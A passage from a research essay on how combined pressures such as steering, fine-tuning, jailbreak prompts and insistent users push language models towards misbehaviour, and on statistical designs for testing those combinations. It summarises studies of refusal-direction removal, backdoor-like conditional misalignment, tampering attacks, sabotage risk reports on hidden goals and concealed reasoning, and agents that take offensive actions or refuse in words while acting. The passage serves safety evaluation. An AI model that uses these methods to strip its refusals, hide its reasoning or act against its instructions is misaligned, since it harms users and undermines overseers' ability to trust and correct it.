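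Mixing good data with bad had a similar result in the conditional misalignment experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. They suggest that a remedy might suppress either broad or narrow misalignment and leave the other in place, because earlier work found that the two correspond to different directions in a model's activations. They also cite work on triggers that make a model change language, which found that the parts of the model these triggers activated overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language. Conditional behaviour may therefore rely on parts the model already uses for other purposes.

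A gate can be hard to distinguish from hidden movement along a shared direction, because both can leave a fine-tuned model looking safe until the right prompt arrives. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that triggers learned in training and ordinary jailbreaks may sometimes work through the same disposition. Measuring the toxic persona feature on ordinary questions could help distinguish a gate from movement along a shared direction. The feature should already be raised if training has moved the model along that direction, but should stay low until the cue appears if there is a gate.

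The choice of good data to mix with the bad may determine which of these happens. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the presence of code didn't indicate which behaviour the training was rewarding. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations, so the presence of code did indicate the rewarded behaviour. A model can reduce its training error by learning such a cue, which would make a gate more likely.

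An apparent gate may also be ordinary addition in log-odds. Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of three parts of a role-play prompt: a persona, a scenario and a set of response instructions. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each part had a larger effect when the other was present. If the rate with both parts was 70%, for example, it would be about 32% with the instructions alone and 16% with the scenario alone. If the rate with neither was 2%, adding log-odds would predict 82% with both. That is higher than 70%, so the two parts would interfere slightly on that scale.

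### Separate and competing routes

If two vectors r and v are perpendicular, removing the part of the activations that lies along v leaves the part along r unchanged at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers transform the activations in non-linear ways, so the two vectors may not act independently there.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that controlled refusal and was perpendicular to the usual one. Removing either direction still weakened the other in later layers. They then applied a stricter condition, searching for directions where removing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear at any layer.

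The model complied with more harmful requests each time Wollschläger and colleagues added another of these independent directions to the set they removed. Removing four had a larger effect than removing the usual direction, and further additions had less effect. Removing several versions of the usual direction, taken from different layers, worked no better than removing one. In this small model, then, pressures accumulated when they acted on independent mechanisms and saturated when they acted on the same one. The researchers call the gains additive, but a rising success rate doesn't show that the effects add exactly on any scale.

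Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of their 11 directions could make models refuse almost everything, but removing one direction often left refusal mostly intact. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a single direction made the model comply with at most 14% of the harmful requests it had refused, while removing one built from all 11 kinds of request made it comply with 81%. Removing some single directions worked much better in Qwen-7B, where the most effective removal led to compliance with 74%. If a model has several partly separate supports for refusal, it may keep refusing when one is removed but comply when a combination of pressures removes several.

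Separate routes can also partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues found two sets of components that carried much of the effect of the response instructions. Undoing the instructions' effect on one set reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 percentage points, and undoing it on the other reduced compliance by 34.4 points. Undoing both reduced it by 53.1 points, compared with the 75 points expected if the two reductions simply added up.

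Steering vectors can interfere with each other too. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) says that adding several at once often degrades the results, because the first changes the activations the others act on. The outcome probably depends on the traits. In *BILLY* (2025), combining vectors for a creative professional and an environmentalist moved the model towards both, whereas a prompt asking for both moved it towards the creative professional but away from the environmentalist.

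A prompt and a steering vector for the same trait also have different side effects. In the *Steer Like the LLM* tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt scored 95.7 for the intended trait, while the best fixed steering vector scored 51.1 when the replies had to be equally coherent. Stronger steering can produce more of the trait but also make replies less coherent, which may change how the model responds to everything else in its context.

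#### How deeply system prompts change a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured which layers' activations change when a model is given a system prompt. They ran 100 ordinary questions through 17 open models with and without each of 20 system prompts, then compared the activations at each layer on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95. The table gives averages for the 14 smaller models.

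| Type of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| **Persona** | 50.3% |
| **Output format** | 44.5% |
| **Subject area** | 26.2% |
| **Safety** | 7.3% |
| **Minimal, such as a near-empty instruction** | 4.9% |

The contrast persisted in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers, while safety prompts changed 9.1%. In the smaller models, a simple classifier could still identify the type of prompt from the activations at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. The safety instructions were therefore detectable in the activations but changed little of the models' processing.

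Usama and Chang argue that this explains why jailbreaks so easily overcome safety prompts. Their numbers are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because their questions covered topics such as facts and reasoning, where an instruction to refuse harmful requests should make little difference. The same instruction might change far more layers when the request is harmful. A small change can also have a large effect if it is along the direction that controls refusal.

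They also found that safety prompts and a prompt removing all restrictions changed almost the same layers by similar amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997. Two instructions that act on the same layers could well cancel, but the similarity scale measures only how much a layer changed, not in which direction. A persona prompt, by contrast, changes many layers that a safety prompt barely changes, so there is less reason to expect the two to cancel neatly.

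### Matching explanations to results

The table applies these explanations to some of the main results on combined pressures.

| Observed result | Best explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering and worked examples add in log-odds (Bigelow and colleagues)** | Shared direction | Separate routes whose effects meet at the output |
| **Steering and fine-tuning on the same questions fall short of their sum (Panickssery and colleagues)** | Shared direction near its limit | Loss of coherence under steering |
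| **Steering against needless refusals makes jailbreaks work better (Goyal and Daumé)** | Shifted threshold | Shared direction |
| **Misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the training data (Dubiński and colleagues)** | Gate | Hidden movement along a shared direction |
| **Honesty steering removes only about half of emergent misalignment (Herbster and colleagues)** | Separate directions | None that fits as well |
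| **Two security prompts catch fewer phishing emails than one (Litvak)** | Competing routes | Shifted threshold |

When a test contains only harmful requests, a shifted threshold and a shared direction explain the results equally well. Adding harmless requests can help to tell them apart, because a change in threshold affects both kinds of request, while a direction specific to harmful behaviour should have little effect on harmless ones.

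If the second security prompt in Litvak's phishing test only raised the threshold for blocking, the agents should also have blocked fewer legitimate emails, and d′ should have stayed the same. The rates needed to check this are missing. Other figures from the study suggest that wording can change more than the threshold. d′ was about 1.3 with the persona that put security first, and about 2.2 with the security-focused system prompt and a more balanced user prompt. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of models.

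Reversals are the strongest evidence against a single shared direction, except where very strong steering may have made the model incoherent. Repeating the test at lower strengths would show whether it did. Such incoherence can't explain the reversal that An and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, because they used only prompts. That reversal could come from competing routes, or from a gate that switches on resistance when an obliging system prompt and a demanding user occur together. Outside researchers can't inspect either model's activations to find out which. They can inspect the open Qwen3 models, but those did not show the reversal.

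## Can the effort needed under one pressure serve as a safety margin?

If a model misbehaves only under heavy pressure, it seems reasonable to expect good behaviour under light pressure of the same kind. Suppose the travel insurer's assistant makes false promises in one conversation in ten once a customer has objected 40 times, and customers almost never object more than four times. The elicitation distance is then ten times the expected load, which an engineer would call a safety factor of ten. That is reassuring for objections alone, but the assistant also has accommodating training and a forty-page system prompt.

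### The argument from effort

Panickssery and colleagues suggested in 2023 that activation steering could support this kind of reasoning. Searching for prompts that expose a flaw is slow, while a steering vector pushes the model directly towards the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour may also occur in ordinary use if a small push produces it. They wrote that if small pushes don't produce it, this "could serve as a stronger guarantee of safety". They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

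Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, start from a similar principle in safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load, so evaluators should test models under stresses at least as extreme as those of real use.

Anthropic has since used a version of the argument in a published risk assessment. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes how hard it was to create misaligned models on purpose for research. One such model sometimes behaved unacceptably, but not consistently across settings. Models trained to lie about certain facts admitted it when pressed. Giving a model a coherent hidden objective took heavy-handed training, and stopping it from readily confessing took more. Anthropic concluded that small deviations from its normal training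 were unlikely to produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from the same month, also has a section on this difficulty.

This argument compares one amount of training with another, so it needs no conversion between different pressures. But the research mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic called the result only "some evidence". *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals. It also warned that Opus 4.6 might differ too much from its predecessor for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. For the same reason, a developer would have to measure elicitation distances again for each model.

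The argument also covers only misbehaviour that comes from a coherent bad goal. A model without such a goal can still misbehave in particular situations. Anthropic acknowledged that its case against this context-dependent misalignment was somewhat weaker and depended more on which scenarios it had tested.

### The failure boundary

The problem with two pressures is easier to see on a graph. Let u be the amount of the first pressure as a percentage of its elicitation distance, and v the same for the second. If failure takes 40 objections, 10 objections give u = 25%. The failure boundary is the line through every combination of u and v that just brings the misbehaviour to the stated rate. It meets each axis at 100%, by the definition of elicitation distance.

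Testing one pressure at a time determines only those two end points. If the effects add in Loewe's sense, meaning that one pressure can replace an equally effective amount of the other, the boundary between the end points is the straight line u + v = 1. The boundary curves inward, towards zero, if the pressures amplify each other, and outward if they saturate. The curved examples in the table are illustrations.

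| Boundary | Equation | Second pressure needed when the first is at 50% | Equal shares that cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowed inward** | √u + √v = 1 | 9% | 25% of each |
| **Straight** | u + v = 1 | 50% | 50% of each |
| **Bowed outward** | u² + v² = 1 | 87% | 71% of each |

On the straight line, where effects add, two pressures at half their elicitation distances together cause failure, even though each has a safety factor of two. With more pressures, the allowance for each one shrinks. If every pressure has a safety factor of ten and stays at its expected level, ten of them together cause failure when effects add. If the inward curve extends to more pressures in the same way, four are more than enough. With the outward curve, it would take 100.

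Bigelow and colleagues measured such a boundary for steering and worked examples. Dividing their formula by the total change in log-odds needed for failure gives:

u + v^(1−α) = 1

Here u is the share of the steering distance, v is the share of the examples, and α reflects how quickly further examples lose their effect. If α is 0.5, the boundary bows inward and 38% of each is enough to reach it. Because behaviour changes quickly near the boundary, a deployment just inside it may show little sign of trouble.

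### Units and failure rates

The boundary in that experiment bows inward because testers measure the pressure by the number of examples, N, and early examples have more effect than later ones. If they measured the same pressure as N^(1−α), the boundary would be straight, with no change in the model. A pressure that gains strength as it continues would make the boundary bow outward, even if the two pressures' effects were additive in log-odds. Calling a model "halfway to failure" therefore means little unless the tester specifies the unit.

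The units for steering and training are even less settled. Panickssery and colleagues scaled their vectors to the same length for every behaviour, but not for every layer. Activations generally grow exponentially in size from layer to layer, so the same steering strength changes them proportionally more in an early layer than in a late one. In fine-tuning, the effect of one training step depends on how many examples it uses and how far the experimenter lets the weights move. A single step can be a large change: Che and colleagues found that one could restore much of the knowledge that earlier training had suppressed.

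The elicitation distance can't always be measured, because strong steering makes a model's writing worse. Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strengths they used for this reason. If the behaviour has not appeared by that limit, the distance is unknown, and recording it as very large would be a mistake.

Measured distances also tend to be too long, because a test finds only the weaknesses its method can reach. A better steering vector or a more persuasive objection might produce the same behaviour with less pressure. Anthropic noted that, in its summer 2026 search for misalignment, a lower failure rate in one model might only mean that nobody had found the version of the scenario that would affect it most.

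The choice of failure rate matters as much as the choice of unit. Bigelow and colleagues put the crossover point at a 50% failure rate, which is convenient for fitting curves but far too high for a serious harm. The table applies their formula to an invented model with baseline log-odds of −12 (a failure rate of about 0.0006%), with the constant γ set to 1 and α set to 0.5.

| Rate that counts as failure | Steering needed alone (in log-odds) | Examples needed alone |
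|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 12.0 | 144 |
| **10%** | 9.8 | 96 |
| **1%** | 7.4 | 55 |
| **0.1%** | 5.1 | 26 |
| **0.01%** | 2.8 | 8 |

Reaching a failure rate of 0.01% instead of 50% takes about a quarter of the steering and about an eighteenth as many examples. Steering worth 1.4 in log-odds and two examples are together enough to reach the lower rate. A tester who had measured how much steering and how many examples it takes to reach 50% would have recorded these amounts as 12% and 1% of the way to failure.

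The right rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how many failures can occur before someone intervenes. Buhl and colleagues' safety case therefore requires the developer to show that the error rate stays below a limit and, separately, that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that rate. They call a setting low-stakes if the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. An insurer might tolerate 100 false promises in a million conversations, or 0.01%. For a harm that must not happen even once in a million decisions, the rate would have to be well below 0.0001%, and no ordinary test could directly measure an elicitation distance for it.

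More generally, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, where researchers try to improve average performance, with alignment research, where they have to limit the worst outcomes.

### How structural engineers combine loads

Structural engineers have long had to deal with loads that arrive together. A steel column may carry the weight of the floors above while the wind bends it, and a column that can bear either load alone may fail under both. Engineers therefore check the combination with an interaction equation. In the American steel design specification, when the compression P is at least 20% of the column's capacity and it bends in only one direction, the check is:

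P/P_c + (8/9)(M/M_c) ≤ 1

M is the bending load, and P_c and M_c are the column's capacities for compression alone and for bending alone. A column at half its compression capacity may use about 56% of its bending capacity, so this boundary bows slightly outward from the straight line.

Engineers also account for the way weight amplifies bending. If a column is already bent, weight on it makes it bend further, and at half the load that would buckle the column, the bending roughly doubles. Engineers calculate the increased bending first and use that figure in the equation.

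Building standards also specify which loads to combine. One American combination adds 1.2 times the building's permanent weight to 1.6 times the load from people and furniture. Another includes the full design wind but reduces the factor for people and furniture to 1.0 or less, since the worst storm is unlikely to come when the floors are fullest. These combinations are less pessimistic than adding every maximum, and engineers can justify this with long weather records and surveys of how people use buildings.

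AI developers have logs of how people use their models, but there is no public standard, comparable to those for loads on buildings, for how much user insistence to combine with a given prompt length. These pressures are also unlikely to be independent. A customer with a refused claim and a payment due that evening will probably write more messages and object more often than other customers. An attacker can also choose the worst combination of pressures for a model, whereas wind doesn't target a building's weakest joint.

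The larger gap is that language models have no theory of failure comparable to the one engineers use for columns. Mechanics explains why a column buckles, and engineers have tested that theory by loading columns until the columns failed. In language models, two pressures can strengthen each other in one model and weaken each other in another, as An and colleagues found for obliging system prompts and demanding users.

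Rigorous results exist for small changes to a model's input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the rate of successful attacks is at most 1 − R, where R measures how reliably the model's output stays the same under changes within a set distance of the original input. If R is 98%, such attacks can succeed at most 2% of the time. The proof assumes that the attack stays within that distance and that any harmful output differs from the original one. The bound doesn't cover jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) or a three-hour argument with a customer, because these all change the input by more than that distance.

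### Strong tests as bounds

A developer who has no equation for how pressures interact might still test the model under a single pressure whose effect is stronger than that of any combination of weaker ones. If the model passed, the developer would not need to know the shape of the boundary between passing and failing.

Che and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge and tried to bring the knowledge back, using five attacks on the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The stronger of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

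Testing with input attacks alone would have given a misleading result. The most successful method of removing the knowledge lowered the model's score on multiple-choice biology questions from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that developers should prioritise resistance to tampering, even for models whose weights they keep private, as a step towards wider robustness.

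However, a strong test is reassuring only if a useful model can pass it, and none did here. After the most effective attack, the lowest score was 36%, from a model that often struggled to write fluently. In the UK AI Security Institute comparison, the upper bound failed for 5 of the 65 models, so it is only a good estimate. All 65 models came from one small model, and the experiment compared fine-tuning with single input attacks, not with combinations.

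The results also concern capabilities, and dispositions are harder to bound in this way. Fine-tuning that restores correct answers about biology is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge, but if fine-tuning makes a model deceive its users, the training may have created that tendency. Almost any model would then fail a strong enough test, and the developer would again have to measure how much training the failure took and try to compare that with a customer's insistence.

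Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success across the 65 models, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. But the main pattern separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Milder changes, such as removing some weights or fine-tuning on ordinary text, behaved more like input attacks. They were also the ones whose success correlated with that of the UK AI Security Institute's attack. The attack with the highest success rate is therefore not necessarily the best predictor of how well other attacks will work.

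Developers can also overestimate how strong their test is. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a hidden space for reasoning and measured how well it could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic described the result as an approximate upper bound, but METR expected that further training could elicit higher scores. METR also criticised the limited evidence on the model's ability to hide its reasoning, because it was gathered without strong methods such as fine-tuning.

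### How large everyday pressures are

Everyday pressures may be so small that even their sum stays far from the boundary, and there is some evidence for this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of activity, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy, and found no confirmed sabotage. The limitations they list include the limited range of scenarios and the models' awareness of being evaluated.

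Ordinary deployment tests combined pressures at realistic levels and in realistic proportions. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is strongest for common combinations. If a million conversations pass without a failure, the average failure rate is probably below about 3 in a million. But a combination that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will have appeared only about ten times, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for that combination.

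Deployed models also face pressures that are easy to overlook. Companies often quantize a model, which means reducing the precision of its weights, to make it cheaper to run. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) points out that quantization, small errors in the weights or activations, and hardware faults may be enough to weaken safety behaviour. On the graph, a model weakened by quantization has already moved away from zero before anyone uses it, so the elicitation distance measured on the full-precision version is longer than the deployed model's.

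Steering for harmless purposes can use up part of the distance in the same way. Xiong and colleagues describe their compliance and formatting vectors as shrinking a safety margin inside the model, because they make its activations for harmful requests look more like those for harmless ones. An attack then has less distance left to cover. This can happen even when the combined effect of steering and attack is smaller than the sum of their separate effects in log-odds, as it was in several of their tests.

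A good result on plain requests is also a poor guide to how much pressure a model can withstand. Li and colleagues found that the larger Qwen models were more sensitive to steering under attack than the smaller ones, even though their attack success rates were lower without steering. A tester who ranked the models by their unsteered rates would have given the larger ones the wider safety margin.

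The break-ins during cybersecurity tests are a more serious counterexample, because they happened without a jailbreak. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, then had the model continue. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so weakening one influence, the appearance of a simulation, was not enough to stop it. The task did call for hacking, and the models never went beyond trying to solve their exercises, so the case is weak evidence about customer service. But it shows that an ordinary instruction to complete a task can be a strong pressure.

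### When the sum of the shares misleads

Adding the shares can overestimate the risk of failure when the effects of the pressures level off, as often happened with the steering and fine-tuning that Panickssery and colleagues built from the same questions. If two pressures act through the same route, and that route can change behaviour only so much, they may never cause failure together.

When failures are rare, the ceiling on the failure rate does little to limit the combined effect of several pressures. Even at a rate of 0.01%, pressures that add in log-odds very nearly multiply the rate. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million conversations and each of five pressures makes this 2.5 times as likely. Together they multiply the rate by about 98, to almost 0.01%. Detecting any one of these effects would take roughly ten million conversations with the pressure and ten million without it.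 Only a shared mechanism with a low limit on its total effect would prevent this build-up, and the developer would need evidence that the pressures act through one.

The sum can also be far too optimistic when a behaviour needs both a particular kind of training and a particular context, like the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. In the earlier example of a gate, the two together raise the rate to 73%, but either alone leaves it below 0.04%. If a rate of 10% counts as failure, neither pressure has an elicitation distance within the range tested, so a tester would probably count each as 0% of the way to failure. But if the interaction grows with the product of the two amounts, about 80% of each is enough to reach 10%. Measuring each pressure alone more carefully within that range would not reveal this failure.

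Anthropic expected narrowly targeted behaviour, such as a backdoor planted through training data, to be "especially difficult to catch", NDTV reported. METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. Anthropic relied on monitoring and security controls, as well as its evidence about the model's dispositions, to address the remaining risk from context-dependent misalignment in Opus 4.6.

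## How can combinations be tested when there are too many to try?

Some failures appear only when pressures act together, so testers have to try combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five pressures that can each be present or absent make 2⁵ = 32 conditions, or 9,600 runs if each condition is run 300 times. Testing each pressure at three levels instead of two makes 243 conditions and 72,900 runs. Ten pressures at two levels would take more than 300,000 runs.

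### How many runs a combination needs

Even 300 runs can easily miss a rare failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate is probably below about 1%. If none of the 9,600 runs fails, the average rate across the 32 conditions is probably below about 0.03%, but one condition could still fail almost 1% of the time. Showing that every condition fails less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 96,000 runs.

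The number of runs therefore matters as much as the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% doesn't even establish that there were no failures if neither the number of trials nor a rounding rule is given.

Measuring an interaction is harder than measuring the effect of one pressure. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose a tester divides N runs equally between the four conditions of a two-by-two design, and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The main effect of a pressure is its average effect with and without the other pressure, so it compares one half of the runs with the other half. The interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of its four averages comes from only a quarter of the runs:

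standard error of a main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

An interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many runs. With 1,200 runs and failure rates around 10%, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about 5 percentage points, but an interaction must be about 10 points for the same chance of detection. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many runs. The ratio is smaller if the tester measures the effect of a pressure acting alone instead of its average effect, because detecting an equally large interaction then takes only twice as many runs.

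When an interaction is measured in log-odds, most of the uncertainty comes from the condition where failures are rarest. This is because the variance of an estimated log-odds is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of runs and p is the failure rate. Suppose the true failure rates are 0.25% with neither pressure, 4.7% with either one alone and 50% with both. With 300 runs in each of the four conditions, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 1.2. Almost 90% of its variance comes from the condition with neither pressure, where the tester should expect less than one failure, so extra runs are most useful there.

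### Full and fractional designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen pressures. Five pressures at two levels each make 32 conditions, or 9,600 runs at 300 per condition. Every run contributes to every comparison, so a tester can estimate the interaction between any two pressures, averaged over the other three, from four groups of 2,400 runs rather than 300. The design can't show the effects of pressures left out of it or of levels between the two tested.

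A fractional design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to study five changes to the design and training of a small language model. The study is about text prediction rather than safety, but the problem has the same form. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations twice each, choosing those with one, three or all five changes switched on.

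The number of changes switched on is always odd, so whenever the first two match (both on or both off), an odd number of the other three must be on. The same comparison therefore measures both the interaction between the first two and the three-way interaction between the others, which statisticians call aliasing. Repeating the runs reduces random error but can't separate the two effects.

Sengupta found that the largest gains mostly added up, with smaller interactions that recurred in the repeat runs. An extra gate in the model's attention layers reduced prediction error when added alone to the basic model, but had almost no average benefit across the combinations.

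Testing a smaller fraction of the combinations can make an interaction look like a main effect. Suppose the first of three pressures does nothing, while the other two raise the failure rate from 1% to 41%, but only together. A tester who runs each pressure alone and then all three together finds rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 41%. The average rate is 21% with the first pressure and 1% without it, so the first pressure seems to add 20 percentage points.

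Fractional designs work when interactions between three or more pressures are negligible, which can depend on whether effects are measured in log-odds or in rates. If the baseline log-odds are −6 and each of three pressures adds exactly 3, the three-way interaction is zero in log-odds but −41 percentage points in rates.

Testing only a fraction of the conditions can also save less than it seems to. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) shows that, with the same total number of runs, it gives no average gain in estimated precision. A fraction is worthwhile when each condition takes a lot of work to set up, as when it requires fine-tuning another model. When the conditions differ only in their prompts, spreading the same runs over all of them takes little extra work and avoids aliasing.

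### Grids and fitted surfaces

A dose-response grid tests several amounts of each pressure in every combination. With five amounts of each, two pressures make 25 conditions and five pressures make 3,125. Fitting a formula to the results reduces the number of runs needed, because each point also provides information about its neighbours. Bigelow and colleagues used a formula with only four adjustable numbers to describe 725 combinations of steering and examples.

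A tester can use a fitted surface to concentrate on the amounts where failure is likely to begin. But a smooth formula fitted to widely spaced points can miss a sudden change between them, or a behaviour that needs one exact cue. It can also fail beyond the range of the data, as the straight-line formula for steering does at high strengths. Predicting combinations left out of the fit, as Bigelow and colleagues did, is a useful check, especially where both pressures are strong.

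### Searching for the worst combination

An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to test next. Broadwater and Broadwater applied this idea to prompts in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). They ran 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, first five times each and then 150 times each. The overall failure rate was almost the same (7.50% and then 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

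The prompts that had not yet failed were then ranked using only the five-run results and features of the prompts. The top tenth contained 25.4% of those that failed in the longer test, about two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. A search over combinations of pressures could save runs in the same way.

A tester who treated the prompts selected by such a search as typical would greatly overestimate how often the model fails. In the top tenth, 40.8% of prompts failed at least once in the longer test, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed the first test. New runs of the worst combination give a fair estimate of its failure rate, without the selection bias that affects published attacks, but they don't measure how often users will encounter it.

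A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe. Searches usually move towards combinations that bring the model closer to failing. If a behaviour requires three pressures at once and any two of them have no visible effect, testing pairs won't guide the search towards all three, and it may miss the behaviour.

### Measuring shifts when nothing fails

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can detect a change in disposition before any failure occurs. The tester writes out an unwanted response and calculates how likely the model is to produce exactly that text. The log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that this takes a single pass through the model.

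Suppose the log-probability of a specific false promise is −14 with no added pressure, −11 with the first pressure, −12 with the second and −6 with both. In 300 ordinary runs per condition, the first three conditions would almost certainly never produce that response, and the fourth would fail to produce it nearly half the time. The interaction can still be calculated from the log-probabilities, which almost equal the log-odds for responses this rare. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline predicts −9, but the actual value is −6, so the interaction is +3.

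The result of testing one wording applies only to that wording. A pressure that makes the assistant more formal could make casual promises less likely and formal ones more likely. Testing many wordings helps, but a tester can't list every way to break a rule.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combined token probabilities with sampling to estimate the rate of a whole class of failures. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes securely, and 2,000 runs typically produced no failures. They then reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the probability of each token u:

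log p_α(u) = log p_base(u) + α[log p_base(u) − log p_tuned(u)] − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and larger values make the suppressed failure more common. The researchers sampled at a value of α where failures were frequent but not close to their maximum rate. From the token probabilities of those failures, they estimated how fast the logarithm of the failure rate was changing, then extended that trend in a straight line back to the two real models.

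Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Each batch used 1,024 labelled runs and a larger number of unlabelled ones to estimate rates as low as a few in 100,000. A tester could repeat the procedure for all four conditions of a two-by-two design. If the errors were independent, a typical error of 0.3 in each condition's log-odds would produce a typical error of about 0.6 in the interaction. The evidence comes from one small model and short pieces of code, and the method requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model.

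Both methods are harder to apply to agents. An agent's later choices depend on the results of its earlier actions, so by step 40 it may be in a situation that none of the prewritten responses fit. Many models also reason before they act, and a test of a fixed response leaves out that reasoning unless the tester supplies it.

What an agent writes can also differ from what it does. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents from three model families expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, yet broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes agents that refuse a request in text while carrying it out with a tool. Log-probabilities are therefore better for choosing which combinations to test than for predicting how often an agent will fail.

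### A preregistered comparison of scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a large comparison of configurations. A scaffold is a program built around a model that may give it tools, have it review its own work or split a task into parts. Gringras preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in four configurations. These were a direct question; ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use; a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer; and map-reduce, which splits the question between several calls to the model and combines their answers. Every configuration used the same 2,617 test items on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. After exclusions, 60,112 results remained.

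| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question** | 75.9% | – |
| **ReAct** | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| **Multi-agent** | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| **Map-reduce** | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided in advance to treat average differences within 2 percentage points as too small to matter in practice. The differences for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that standard, even though both were statistically significant. Setting such a margin lets a researcher distinguish good evidence that an effect is negligible from a lack of evidence.

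The averages hide large differences in how the same scaffold affects different models. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An average effect near zero would therefore not be a good reason to skip testing a particular model.

Much of the effect of map-reduce may come from how the study measured safety. The scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing on parts of a question. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models, but none in Llama 4. In a separate experiment with 4,400 runs, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also used different scoring methods. A tester who changes a pressure and the format together can't tell which caused the result.

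Despite preregistering the study, Gringras replaced the original sycophancy questions after realising that they tested factual knowledge, added a sixth model and changed the main statistical method. The paper lists these changes, so readers can judge them. The study compared scaffolds one at a time and found that their effects depend on the model. It doesn't show how a scaffold's effect combines with those of fine-tuning or an insistent user.

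### A test plan for three pressures

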